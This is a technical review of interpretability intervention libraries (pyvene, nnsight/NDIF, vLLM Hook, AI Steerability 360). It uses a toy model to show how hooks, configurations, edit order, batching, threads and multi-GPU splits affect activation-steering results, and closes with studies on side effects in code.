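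Errors can also be harder to trace. If `AddTwo` doesn't return a value, the exception comes from `Double`, even though `Double` is correct. Inside compiled JAX code, an ordinary `print` shows a placeholder with a shape instead of the numbers. Penzai's arrays have named axes, so researchers don't have to remember their order, but each array still stores its axes in some order internally, and two arrays with the same axis names can fail to match. The developers' guide has a short section on fixing these errors.

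Compilation can bring back a problem from the section on hooks. If a compiled JAX function takes the model as an argument, JAX recompiles it when the model's structure changes. If the function instead reads `model` from the surrounding notebook, JAX keeps using the value `model had at the first run`. Assigning `steered` to `model` later doesn't change the output for inputs of the same shape, so the original and steered runs both give 3 and the measured effect is 0.

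In return, copying allows some edits that hooks handle badly. Johnson's examples include replacing a layer with a linear approximation of itself, and the edited models still run across several devices. Johnson also argues that hooks' global state works poorly with JAX's transformations, which is a good reason for a JAX library to avoid hooks but a weaker reason for PyTorch users to switch. A later section covers experiments on whether immutability reduces mistakes.

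### Pure code with the wrong site

Suppose the researcher writes `m.sublayers[1]` instead of `m.sublayers[0]`. The selector picks `Double`, and the new layer adds 2 to h2. At x = 2, h2 rises from 6 to 8 and the output is 5 instead of 7, so steering h1 appears to have half its true effect. The original model is untouched, no state has leaked, and anyone who reruns the code will get 5 again.

An intervention can also fail without an error when its name matches nothing. `functional_call` does not check names unless the researcher sets `strict=True`, so a misspelled `layer2.bais` should give the baseline output. Pyro's `do` acts only when a name matches a site, so `data={"Z": 1}` leaves `z` random. In Penzai, an edit to an empty selection changes nothing.

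Penzai's *Selectors and Selections* (2024) demonstrates a partial guard against selection mistakes. Adding `.assert_count_is(1)` to a selection stops the program unless the selection contains exactly one node. This catches an empty selection, or a selection by type that picks up every attention layer when the researcher wanted one. It would not catch `sublayers[1]`, which selects one node as intended.

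A test can miss an error in an edit if it repeats that error. NNsight's example zeroes `output[0]` in the edited model and then asserts that `output[0]` is all zeros. If the layer returns a plain tensor, `output[0]` is only the first prompt in the batch, so the test would pass even though the other prompts were not edited.

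## Interventions written as data: configuration files and intervention graphs

It is hard to tell what code will change in a model without running it. Some libraries therefore use deferred execution, in which the researcher describes the intervention before the model runs. In the toy model, the description might be `{"site": "h1", "edit": "add", "value": 2}`. Before any run, a program can check that the model has a value called h1, count the edits, or compare the description with an earlier one. The researcher can also store the description with the results or send it to another machine.

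A description records only what its format has fields for. This description has no field for the input, so it specifies the edit but not the output of 7. It also needs software to carry it out, which may well use hooks.

### A pyvene configuration, field by field

Wu and colleagues built pyvene around a configuration written as a Python dictionary, which they contrast with libraries where researchers write interventions as code. Their first example sets three dimensions of an MLP output in GPT-2 to zero. The first three entries below are in the configuration, and the rest are arguments to a later call.

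| Entry | Value | Written in | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `layer` | 0 | configuration | the layer |
| `component` | `mlp_output` | configuration | the tensor within the layer |
| `intervention_type` | `VanillaIntervention` | configuration | the kind of edit: replace the old value |
| `base` | "The capital of Spain is" | call | the input |
| `unit_locations` | 3 | call | the token position |
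| `subspaces` | 10, 11, 12 | call | the dimensions |
| `source_representations` | zeros | call | the new value |

The configuration alone doesn't show that this is a zero ablation. In their next example, Wu and colleagues use the same configured model but pass a second prompt, "The capital of Italy is", as the source, which makes the experiment a patch. With the same configuration, leaving out `subspaces` would replace all 768 numbers of the MLP output instead of three.

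The position is also ambiguous. According to a comment in the code, position 3 is the third token, which would be "of". In a later example, index 3 is the fourth token, which here would be "Spain", a much more sensible word to patch with "Italy".

The example ends with `pv_gpt2.save(...)`, which saves the configured model to a folder and can upload it to Hugging Face for others to load. Wu and colleagues describe the shared file as a serialised configuration, so it should contain the layer, the component, the kind of edit and any constant source value the researcher wrote into it. If the intervention has trained parameters, such as a learned direction, a usable copy must include those too. The prompt, position, dimensions and zeros were given in an earlier call, not in the `save` line, so a colleague who loads the file still needs the original script to repeat the ablation.

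The configuration can also omit details of a custom edit. In one of the examples, it refers to a custom class, `MultInt`, that multiplies an activation by 0.3. If someone changes 0.3 to 0.5 inside the class, the configuration stays the same.

The code can also pass the wrong configuration. In the example that adds noise to the input, Wu and colleagues build a configuration called `noising_config` but pass `config` to the model. This causes an error in a fresh session, but in a notebook where an earlier cell defined `config`, pyvene would use that older configuration without a message. Researchers should therefore record the configuration from the object that ran, not from the variable they meant to pass.

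pyvene carries out the configuration with two kinds of hook, one that saves activations and one that overwrites them. Recurrent models call the same module once per time step, so pyvene keeps a counter for each hook and edits only at the chosen step. The researcher specifies the step and doesn't have to write the counter.

### nnsight's intervention graph

A configuration limits researchers to edits the library has named and classes they add themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues instead recorded the individual operations of an experiment in an intervention graph (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024; ICLR 2025).

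They start from a computation graph of the model with two kinds of node. Variable nodes are values, and apply nodes are operations, which in nnsight are PyTorch modules. Arrows run only between a value and an operation. Each value comes from one operation but can go to several, while each operation can take several values but returns one. With operations in brackets, the toy model is the chain

x → [+1] → h1 → [×2] → h2 → [−3] → y

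An intervention is a small graph of its own, plus two sets of arrows that connect it to the model. Getters carry a value from the model to an operation in the intervention. Setters carry a value from the intervention back to an operation in the model. If V and A are the model's values and operations, and V′ and A′ are the intervention's, then

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

To steer h1 by 2, the intervention needs one operation, [+2], and its result, h1′. The getter runs from h1 to [+2], and the setter runs from h1′ to [×2]. At x = 2, h1 is 3, h1′ is 5, and the output is 7. The formal definition only adds nodes and arrows, so taken literally, [×2] would receive both h1 and h1′. A reader has to understand that h1′ replaces h1.

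The combined graph must not contain a cycle, which is a path of arrows that leads back to its start. If the getter read h2 and the setter passed it to [×2] in place of h1, [×2] would need its own result before it could run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues rule this out by requiring that no path lead from an operation that receives a setter's value to a value that a getter reads. They also forbid the corresponding backward path inside the intervention. The researcher can still make this copy with two runs, by saving h2 = 6 from the first and using it as h1 in the second, which gives 2·6 − 3 = 9.

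The rule makes sense only for a getter and a setter in the same edit. Applied to every pair in an experiment, it would forbid steering h1 and then reading y, which most experiments do. Software should check the combined graph of all the edits, because edits that are valid separately can form a cycle together. For example, in a model with two parallel branches, one edit could copy from the end of the first branch to the start of the second, while another copies from the end of the second to the start of the first.

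### Three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare hooks and nnsight on one experiment. They give Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and, at the last token, set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 in the input of the MLP's `down_proj` in `layers[16]`. This inverts the meaning of the output. For example, the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

| Step | With a PyTorch hook | With nnsight |
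|---|---|---|
| State the edit | `input[0][:,-1,neurons] = 10`, inside a function | `mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10` |
| Attach it | `mlp.register_forward_pre_hook(...)` | automatic |
| Run the model | tokenize the prompt, then `lm(**inputs)` | `with lm.trace(prompt):` around the edit |
| Keep the output | returned by the call | `lm.output.save()` |
| Detach it | `hook.remove()` | automatic |

The hook version takes six lines and the nnsight version three, but the more important difference is when the edit line runs. Python runs it during the model's computation in the hook version, but before the model starts in the nnsight version described in the paper. There, `mlp.input` is a placeholder for a tensor that doesn't exist yet. Each operation on a placeholder adds a node to the graph and returns another placeholder.

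When the `with` block ends, nnsight attaches hooks to the modules that the graph refers to and runs the model. As each hook fires, nnsight runs the part of the graph that depends on that module, and afterwards it removes the hooks. It deletes each value once no remaining node uses it, unless the researcher has called `.save()` on it.

The finished graph should contain the module, the position −1, the three neuron numbers and the value 10, because these are arguments of its nodes. A hook function instead looks up `neurons` each time it runs, so it edits different neurons if another notebook cell has changed that list. Researchers can store the graph as JSON, a text format, and track its versions as they would for source code.

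nnsight can also check a graph before the real run. It passes fake tensors through the model, which have shapes and number types but no contents. This would catch an attempt to copy a tensor into one of a different shape, but not a researcher typing 349 instead of 394.

A second example in the paper seems to contain a similar mistake. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patch an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum's city into the same prompt about the Louvre, which changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". They copy from the last token of "Colosseum", at position 5, to the last token of "Louvre", at position 6. But the text after the two names is identical, and the hook version pads on the left, which aligns the ends of the prompts. The two tokens must have the same position, so 5 and 6 can't both be right. The nnsight version uses the same two numbers and leaves the padding side to the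 library. A stored graph would preserve the error, but a later reader could find it there.

That example also accesses the layer's output with `output[0]`, so the same graph would stop with an error on a version of transformers where a Llama layer returns a plain tensor. A stored graph therefore needs an accompanying record of the library versions.

### Running a graph on NDIF

Adding `remote=True` to the trace sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded for researchers to share. NDIF queues the request, runs the graph with the chosen model, and returns only the values the researcher saved.

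Very large models need several GPUs, and each may hold only a slice of an activation. Neuron 8929 of the whole vector could then have a different index on the GPU that holds it. NDIF gathers the full tensor before applying the edit and splits it again afterwards, so the researcher can use the same index for any arrangement of GPUs.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed 43.6 seconds to load the Llama-3.1-70B weights on their own hardware and 2.0 seconds to run activation patching. With NDIF, setup took 0.7 seconds and the run took 2.4 seconds. NDIF saves time because users don't have to load the model, but once the model is loaded, repeated runs are slightly faster locally.

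The main benefit for outside checking is that a second group can rerun an experiment without rebuilding the first group's setup. However, both runs would share any fault in NDIF's copy of the model, so a rerun elsewhere is a stronger test. NDIF also doesn't give access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation but argue that companies could offer the same kind of interface without revealing their weights.

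### From a graph to running code

Later versions of nnsight work differently. nnsight's project page for version 0.6.2 gives four steps:

1. When Python reaches the `with model.trace(...)` line, nnsight captures the source code of the block and leaves the block without running it.
2. nnsight runs the captured code in a worker thread, a second line of execution alongside the model.
3. When the code asks for a module's `.output`, the thread waits until the model has computed it.
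4. A PyTorch hook passes the real tensor to the thread, and the code continues.

The project page for nnsight 0.8.4, from November 2026, doesn't mention threads, but its description matches on the main point. Researchers write the block in the order the model executes, and reading a module's `.output` gives them the real tensor once the model reaches that module.

The change most likely came with version 0.5. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, which covers features of 0.5 and mentions one of its development builds, already requires researchers to access a model's parts in the order the model runs them. This rule is necessary for threads that wait for values, but wasn't for the earlier graphs, because their arrows determined the order of operations regardless of the order of the lines of code.

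What researchers gained is ordinary Python. Suppose someone wants to steer h1 by 2 only when it is greater than 2:

`if layer1.output > 2:`

`    layer1.output = layer1.output + 2`

With a placeholder, Python can't tell whether the condition in the first line is true, because h1 has no value yet. The researcher would have to rewrite the condition as arithmetic, for example h1 + 2·(h1 > 2), where the bracket counts as 1 or 0. Loops over data also needed special constructs. In the paper's training examples, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use nnsight's own `session.iter` in one case and a replacement for Python's `list` in another. They state that nnsight can express any experiment written with hooks, but a hook containing an `if` had to be rewritten first. With real tensors, the two lines above work as written.

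The order rule is the most visible drawback. Code that reads layer 2 and then layer 1 fails, because the model has already passed layer 1 when the code tries to read it. The rule also applies within a layer, where attention comes before the MLP, and to gradients, where the researcher has to fetch the activation before the logits. The 0.6.2 page describes both a deadlock, in which the thread waits for a value that will never come, and an `OutOfOrderError` for this mistake. The researcher will notice either one, so the rule slows the work but shouldn't corrupt results.

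An intervention graph contains the operations and their numbers, whereas source code also depends on variables defined elsewhere. For example, the line `layer1.output = layer1.output + alpha` doesn't contain the value of `alpha`. nnsight must be able to collect the values that a block needs, since remote runs still work in version 0.8.4, but a researcher who saves only the script doesn't have them.

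Conditions also make the edit depend on the input. With the `if` above, x = 2 gives h1 = 3, so the code steers h1 and the output rises from 3 to 7. With x = 0, h1 is 1, so the code doesn't change it and the output stays at −1. The average change over the two inputs is 2, while steering both would give an average of 4. A reader who has the code but not the values of h1 can't tell whether an average of 2 reflects a weak effect on every input or a strong effect on half of them.

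A service that accepts Python blocks instead of a graph also needs some other protection. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had criticised Garcon, Anthropic's earlier tool, because it ran arbitrary code and so users could not share a model safely.

The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* still presents an experiment as an intervention graph, but only some versions of nnsight represent experiments that way. Papers that cite *NNsight and NDIF* for their method may now describe the wrong kind of record, so a paper that used nnsight should give the version.

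### vLLM Hook: a file that a request can override

Configuration files are also used with models that serve many requests. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM that can read or change activations while the model generates text. A JSON file specifies what to read or change, and Ko, Fang and colleagues hope that developers will share these files.

The sample file is for detecting prompt injection, in which text from outside tries to override the model's instructions. It contains the model's name, 41 attention heads listed as pairs of layer and head, and a setting that limits one of the saved tensors to the last token. It only reads activations. For steering, the file has a section that gives the method, the coefficient, the layers and the path to the vector.

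Each request can override these settings. Suppose the file for the toy model sets a coefficient of 1 and a vector of 2 at h1. At x = 2, the output is 7 if a request keeps these settings and 3 if it sets the coefficient to 0. If a request sets the coefficient to 3, h1 becomes 3 + 3·2 = 9, h2 becomes 18, and the output is 15.

All three requests run under the same file, so the file alone doesn't show which intervention each one received. A complete record must include the settings that applied to each request after any overrides. Overrides let an operator compare several strengths without restarting the server, but someone who archives only the file will lose the overrides.

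The four steering entries also leave some details open:

- The path identifies a file, not its contents. If a researcher recomputes the vector and saves it under the same name, the configuration doesn't change. (A later section covers fingerprints, which would reveal this.)
- None of the four entries is for token positions, so a reader can't tell from them whether the steering also acts on the prompt.
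- An entry for the layer doesn't show which of vLLM's two pieces of the residual stream the edit changes, which matters for an edit scaled to the activation's length.

The plug-in can also run in two ways. By default, it builds the edit into CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that vLLM replays for speed. It can instead attach ordinary PyTorch hooks, which run only when vLLM isn't using CUDA graphs. Both should give the same result, but a researcher who finds a discrepancy will need to know which was active.

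### Inspectability against expressiveness

| Stored description | What a program can check before the run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| pyvene configuration | layer, component, kind of edit | input, positions, dimensions, often the new values |
| nnsight graph | every operation and the site it acts on | weights, library versions |
| nnsight source code | the sites that appear in the text | outside variables, which branch ran |
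| vLLM Hook file | method, coefficient, layers, vector path | overrides, contents of the vector file |

A restricted format is easier to check but not necessarily more complete. pyvene's configuration is the simplest of the four to read, but it omits most of what distinguishes one experiment from another, leaving those details in the call, which is ordinary code. Adding fields for positions, dimensions and values would fix this without making the format harder to run.

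The intervention graph comes closest to being both expressive and easy to inspect. It covers all 217 of PyTorch's basic tensor operations, and a program can still list every setter and confirm that the experiment writes to no other site. But conditions and loops were awkward to express in the graph, and nnsight's developers moved to running code directly. This is some evidence that researchers value ordinary Python more than a record they can inspect, although nobody seems to have measured whether either design leads to fewer mistakes.

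Speed is little reason to choose one of these libraries over another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the graph version of nnsight with pyvene, TransformerLens and baukit, a small hook-based library. Activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds in all four.

Researchers could also write ordinary Python, and the library could produce the data by logging each edit as the code runs. For the conditional steering above, the log would contain "h1: 3 → 5" for x = 2 and nothing for x = 0, information that the source code lacks.

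## Several interventions at once: order, batches and shared models

A log of edits has to record their order, because a description like "we steered and ablated h1" can refer to two experiments with different results. In the toy model at x = 2, adding 2 to h1 and then zeroing it gives −3, while zeroing it first and then adding 2 gives 1.

### When the order changes the result

Researchers sometimes delete one direction from an activation and steer along another. Let v be the direction to delete and u the direction to steer along, both of length 1, and let a be the strength. Adding first and then deleting gives

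h + a·u − (v·(h + a·u))v = h − (v·h)v + a·u − a(v·u)v

Deleting first and then adding gives

h − (v·h)v + a·u

The two results differ by a(v·u)v, which is the part of the steering vector that lies along v. Deletion removes this part only when done second. The difference does not depend on h, so it is the same for every input.

For example, take v = (1, 0), u = (0.6, 0.8), a = 5 and h = (2, 1). The steering vector a·u is (3, 4). Adding it first gives (5, 5), and deleting the component along v then gives (0, 5). Deleting first gives (0, 1), and adding then gives (3, 5). Only the first order leaves no component along v in the final activation.

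The two edits commute (their order makes no difference) when u is perpendicular to v. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, with v·u typically around 0.016. At a strength of 5, the results of the two orders then differ by a vector of length about 0.08. Directions that researchers extract from related prompts may overlap much more.

When two directions overlap, deleting the second can reintroduce a component along the first. With the same numbers, deleting v and then u gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along v. Deleting u and then v gives (0, −0.6), which has a component along u. To remove both, the researcher has to replace the second direction with its part perpendicular to the first before deleting it. If v is deleted first, that replacement is (0, 1).

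Here are some other pairs of edits, with the final value of h1 when it starts at 3:

| Edits to h1 | In this order | In reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2, add 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Add 2, set to zero | 0 | 2 |
| Patch in 5, patch in 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Add 2, multiply by 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Add 2, add h1's own length | 10 | 8 |

Edits at different layers run in layer order, so an edit at layer 5 runs before one at layer 10 even if the researcher wrote the layer 5 edit second. The later edit can undo the earlier one, because the residual stream carries a steering vector added at layer 5 up to layer 10, where a deletion can remove it.

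The safest way to describe several edits at one site is to give a single formula for the new value, such as h − (v·h)v + 5u, so that readers don't have to guess the order in which the edits were applied.

### How the libraries settle the order

PyTorch runs a module's forward hooks in registration order, except that `prepend=True` puts a new hook ahead of the existing ones. TransformerLens does the same. Because each prepended hook goes to the front, two of them run in reverse order. A researcher who registers "add 2" and then "set to zero", both with `prepend=True`, gets 2 instead of 0.

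In the forum thread *How do I set the order of pytorch hooks?*, a user wanted hooks that ablate attention heads to run before hooks that record attention weights. `prepend=True` fixed the order, but the recorded weights stayed the same because a forward hook runs after the module has computed its attention weights and used them to compute its output. Zeroing the output at that point can't change the weights. Reordering the hooks also can't fix the ablation itself, which cuts the attention module's output into 32 slices and zeroes one slice per head. In Hugging Face models with this layout, the output comes after a projection that mixes the heads, so a slice doesn't correspond to a single head.

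pyvene has a parallel and a serial mode, which differ in where the new values come from. In parallel mode, all the edits apply to one run on the base input. In serial mode, each edit applies to a model that the earlier edits have already changed. Suppose the base input is x = 2, and a researcher patches in h1 from x = 4, which is 5, and h2 from x = 0, which is 2. In parallel mode, both values go into the base run. The 2 overwrites whatever h1 produced, and the output is −1. In serial mode, the 5 goes into the run on x = 0 and makes its h2 equal to 10. That 10 then goes into the base run, and the output is 7.

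Wu and colleagues demonstrate both modes by combining "language" from one prompt with "Italy" from another. "Italian" is among the five most likely next tokens in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell from that result which mode ran. Their paper gives no rule for two parallel edits at the same position. Making one parallel call that both adds 2 to the activation there and sets it to zero would show how an installed version handles this case.

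In *AI Steerability 360*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) present an IBM Research toolkit that combines several steering methods in one pipeline. They call each method a control and sort controls by whether they change the prompt, the weights or architecture, the activations, or the decoding, which picks tokens from the model's scores. The order of execution across these kinds is mostly obvious, since a model has to process the prompt before it computes activations.

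The effect of training order is less obvious. A pipeline's `steer()` method first trains any controls that need training. If one control changes the weights and another computes a steering vector from activations, the vector depends on which control is trained first. Suppose the first control changes the toy model's first line from h1 = x + 1 to h1 = 3x, and the second subtracts h1 at x = 2 from h1 at x = 4. The result is 2 before the change and 6 after it.

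Activation controls are hooks, so two at the same layer should run in the order the pipeline registers them. But they might not edit any of the same tokens. ActAdd, one of the toolkit's steering methods, injects its vectors only in the first forward pass, which processes the prompt. According to the paper, CAA, another of these methods, adds its vector after the prompt, but the sample code sets `token_scope="all"`, which would presumably include the prompt.

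Miehling and colleagues suggest using the toolkit to study the effect of composition order. They tried one combination, pairing a method that rescales attention with one that searches over possible continuations. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the pair could give a better trade-off between truthful and informative answers than either method alone. This provides little evidence about order, because the search works on what the model produces and so can't come first. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* covers a wider range of methods, including knowledge editing, and provides metrics for the effects of applying several to the same model in sequence.

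### Several prompts in one batch

A researcher can run the baseline and the intervention in one pass by batching both prompts. In nnsight, each prompt gets its own block of code, called an invoke, which accesses only that prompt's rows of the tensor. An example in the NNsight AI Agent Guide enters "Hello World" twice and zeroes an MLP output for the second copy only. With two copies of x = 2 in the toy model, zeroing h1 this way gives outputs of 3 and −3, so the measured effect is 6, which is correct. A plain hook with `output[:] = 0` would zero both rows, so both outputs would be −3 and the measured effect would be 0.

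nnsight runs invokes one at a time in the order in which the code defines them. Even so, patching from one invoke into another can fail, because both wait for the same layer. The second may reach the line that uses the saved activation before the first has received it. The library's remedy is a barrier, a point where the invokes wait for each other. The first invoke calls it after reading the activation, and the second calls it before writing.

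Without a barrier, the second invoke stops with a `NameError`, according to the guide. In a notebook, though, a leftover variable with the same name could hide the mistake. The guide is also inconsistent, because its introduction to batching copies embeddings from one prompt to another at the same module without a barrier.

An invoke without a prompt covers the whole batch. The guide describes it in one place as another thread working on the same batch and in another as a new forward pass. If it runs in the same pass as earlier invokes, it reads the values they edited, but a new pass might not include those edits. Counting how often a hook on the first layer fires would show which description is correct for an installed version.

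### Two threads and one model

Servers often handle requests in several threads, which share the program's objects. A hook on a shared model affects every thread that calls it.

Suppose two threads share a model. Ana's thread attaches a hook that adds 2 to h1, and Ben's attaches one that sets h1 to zero. At x = 2, the correct outputs are 7 for Ana and −3 for Ben. When both hooks are attached before the runs start, Ana and Ben both get −3 if Ana's hook was registered first, or 1 if Ben's was. A baseline run at that moment gives the same number. A `with` block doesn't prevent this, because it limits how long a hook stays attached, not which threads it affects. If Ana clears all hooks from the model, she also removes Ben's.

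Hugging Face's transformers library had a similar fault in its own code for collecting attention weights and hidden states. On each call that asked for them, the library replaced the `forward` methods of the relevant modules with versions that also recorded the results, a practice called monkey patching. It restored the originals afterwards. With two threads, events could happen in this order:

1. Thread A saves the original method and installs its recorder.
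2. Thread B saves the current method, which is A's recorder, and installs its own recorder around it.
3. A finishes and restores the original, so B records nothing more from that module.
4. B finishes and puts back the method it saved. A's recorder is now on the model for good and keeps storing activations.

Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, reproduced the fault with two threads that repeatedly generated 100 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both used the same prompt without random sampling, so every run should have collected the same values. Instead, the collected values were "fully random", and memory use grew without limit.

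The new code, which Hugging Face merged in February 2026, installs forward hooks the first time someone asks for these outputs and leaves them in place. Each hook finds the list to write to through a context variable. According to the documentation for Python's *contextvars*, each thread has its own stack of contexts, so a value that one thread sets does not reach the others. Threads can therefore share the hooks while writing to separate lists. A small forward pass with output capture took 34.1 milliseconds with the new code, down from 35.3.

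The fix doesn't cover compiled models, because `torch.compile` can't trace the lookup of a context variable. These models use an ordinary global variable instead and remain unsafe with several threads. The maintainers did not backport the fix to version 4 of the library. The fix also protects only the library's own recording, so a hook that a researcher attaches to edit activations still affects every thread.

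Researchers could use the same pattern for edits. A permanent hook on `layer1` would look up a context variable called `edit` and apply the function stored there, if any. Ana's thread sets `edit` to "add 2" and gets 7, while a baseline in Ben's thread gives 3. Server threads usually handle many requests, so if Ana forgets to reset her edit, it would affect the next request on her thread. Since Python 3.14, a `with` statement can set such a variable and reset it at the end. If Ana sets the edit in one thread and runs the model in another, the model may return 3 without raising an error.

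The change at Hugging Face probably also affects what the recorded values mean. A replaced `forward` method runs before any forward hook, so the old code would have recorded a layer's output before a steering hook changed it. This may explain why the library's attention output seemed to the forum user to come from before the hooks took effect. The new code records with a hook, which should run in registration order. The model outputs 7 either way, but later runs record h1 as 3 if someone requested hidden states before attaching `add_two`, and as 5 if `add_two` was attached first.

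Swapping layer classes can also create shared state. Transformers' *model output tracing* describes a global registry in which the pattern `.*Attention$` replaces every class whose name ends in "Attention". A replacement registered for one experiment could therefore be applied to models that another experiment loads later in the same program.

### Many users on one server

NDIF runs many researchers' experiments on one loaded model, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call co-tenancy. Each user's intervention graph applies only to one run, and users get a copy of the weights, so they can't change the originals. Otherwise, if one user steered the toy model by raising a bias from 0 to 4, everyone else's baseline at x = 2 would become 7.

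If a researcher sends a baseline and an intervened run as separate requests, and the service updates something in between, the two can run on different versions of the model. nnsight's sessions avoid most of this risk by sending several runs as one request. In one example from the guide, the first run saves the layer 5 activation at the last token of "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of". The second run is a baseline on "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of", and the third repeats that prompt with the saved activation patched in.

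Serving engines such as vLLM process tokens from different users' requests in one batch, so per-request steering has to track which request each token came from. For token i, the new activation is

h_i + α_i·v_i

where α_i and v_i are the strength and vector for that token's request, and α_i is 0 if the request has no steering. Suppose one user steers by 2 at x = 2 while another runs a baseline at x = 4. The two values of h1 should go from 3 and 5 to 5 and 5, and both outputs should be 7. A hook that adds 2 to the whole tensor gives 5 and 7, and the outputs are 7 and 11. The user who asked for steering gets the correct result, and only the other user, who did nothing unusual, gets a wrong one.

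If an engine shares a prompt's key-value cache between requests, one user's steering can also affect another user's output, unless the engine matches cache entries by intervention as well as by text.

### Models split across devices

Researchers can fit a large model on several GPUs by putting whole layers on different GPUs. Each activation is then complete on one device, and the researcher only has to move the steering vector to that device, since PyTorch raises an error if the two are on different devices. In the NNsight guide, the code draws random noise on the CPU and then moves it to the layer's device. This also makes the noise easier to reproduce, because a GPU generally produces different random numbers than a CPU from the same seed.

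Tensor parallelism instead splits the weights within a layer. Each GPU computes a share of the layer's result, and the GPUs then add their shares. In the simplified transformer layer, the MLP's output of 6 might consist of 4 on one GPU and 2 on another. Adding 1 after the sum gives 7, but adding 1 on each GPU before the sum gives 5 + 3 = 8. On eight GPUs, the same mistake would make steering eight times as strong as stated. Zeroing before the sum works only if every GPU does it, since any share that isn't zeroed remains in the result.

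When NDIF splits a model across GPUs, each GPU receives the full intervention graph but holds only a slice of the weights. An edit that adds random noise would therefore need the same seed on every GPU, or the GPUs' copies of the activation would no longer match.

In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) record and steer activations in tensor-parallel models with up to 70 billion parameters. They replace chosen layers with wrappers that record and steer while the model generates text. Recording activations for 100 tokens from LLaMA-3.1-8B took 4 seconds in a single pass, compared with 166 seconds for a method that reruns the model for each layer. They report that the models' answers shift steadily as the steering strength α increases.

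However, the paper describes the steering site in two ways. Desai and colleagues mostly write that they inject the vector after layer normalisation, but their formula adds it to the attention output. In a typical layer, these are different tensors. Adding 1 to the attention output of the simplified layer raises r_mid from 12 to 13 and r_out from 18 to 19.5. Adding 1 only to the MLP's input, which is the output of the second normalisation, raises r_out from 18 to 18.5. They also limit the size of the edit and scale it by layer, so α alone doesn't determine how much they added. To repeat the experiment, a reader would have to find these details in the code, along with whether the addition comes before or after the GPUs combine their shares.

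## What software engineering studies show about side effects and errors

A leaked hook can spoil a baseline, but it is hard to say how often this happens or whether a different interface would have prevented it. No published study appears to compare stateful and functional intervention libraries directly. Software engineering researchers have measured how people cope with side effects, mutable data and leftover state in ordinary programs, though, and some of their results carry over to interventions.

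### Reading expressions with side effects

In the C language, `i++` gives the current value of `i` and then adds 1 to it, while `++i` adds 1 first. Both can appear inside a longer expression, as in this line:

`if (++i != 0) x = i++; else x = --i;`

If `i` starts at 2, the test raises it to 3, the assignment sets `x` to 3, and `i` ends at 4. To avoid side effects inside expressions, a programmer would write each change to `i` as its own statement.

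Dolado, Harman and colleagues (2003), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Influence of a Type of Side Effects*, tested whether people understand code better without side effects. Because they had no more than 18 subjects, they used a crossover design, in which everyone answered questions about both versions, with one group starting with the side effects and the other without them. Comparing each person's results across the two versions made differences in ability matter less. A program called LinSERT removed the side effects automatically, so the researchers could not choose flattering rewrites by hand.

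Third- and fourth-year computer science students took a test on simple code fragments and, a week later, one on more complex programs. A group of professionals took the simple test. In all three tests, people gave more correct answers in less time when the code had no side effects. On the complex programs, the difference in scores was statistically significant (F = 34.9, p < 0.001). The order in which students saw the versions with and without side effects made no detectable difference to their scores on the simple test (F = 0.73, p = 0.41).

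The times are weaker evidence, because they also depended on whether people were in their first or second round (p = 0.012 for students on the simple test and p = 0.019 for professionals). Dolado and colleagues call this a learning effect but say they don't know what caused it.

A larger experiment in Java points the same way. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, adapted an earlier study of C to test 14 small code patterns that people tend to misread. They asked 132 students to write down what short programs would print. Three of the patterns involve side effects much like those in the 2003 experiment:

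| Pattern | Wrong answers with it | Wrong answers without it | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a value, then increase it: `V1 = V2++` | 17 of 31 (55%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 12.95 (3.26 to 51.42) |
| Increase a value, then use it: `V1 = ++V2` | 17 of 34 (50%) | 10 of 37 (27%) | 2.70 (1.00 to 7.26) |
| Increase values inside a logical test | 22 of 27 (81%) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 11.00 (3.09 to 39.21) |

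Langhout and Aniche overstate the effects by describing odds ratios as how many times "more likely" a mistake is. For the first pattern, the odds of a wrong answer rose about thirteenfold, but the share of wrong answers rose about sixfold, which is still a large effect for two characters of code.

The students were mostly in their first year, and some didn't know what `++V1` meant. Others knew the operator but not which value it returned. One wrote, "I always forget where V1++ evaluates to (old or new value)." Researchers reading a saved activation that someone edited in place must also work out whether it holds the old or new value. Formatting also caused errors, not just side effects. Removing the indentation from code without braces led to 17 wrong answers out of 33, compared with none out of 26 with the indentation.

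Wadler (2012), a programming language researcher, discussed the 2003 experiment in a blog post. The programmers' trouble surprised him less than the fact that experienced ones did no better. A commenter replied that experienced programmers probably had little practice with such fragments, because they had learned to avoid them decades earlier. A count cited by Langhout and Aniche partly answers this, since it found confusing patterns about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects. However, many of the patterns it covers have nothing to do with side effects. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites later studies that link such patterns to bug-prone Java code and to greater visual effort in Python.

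These experiments apply most directly to the code inside a hook. The students made mistakes on details like the difference between `output += 2` and `output = output + 2`. The experiments apply less directly to a hook attached 30 notebook cells earlier, because the students could see all the code they needed, whereas someone reading `model(x)` can't see the hook. Working with a hidden hook seems harder. Dolado and colleagues suspected that side effects spanning several functions might be as bad or worse, but left this for future work.

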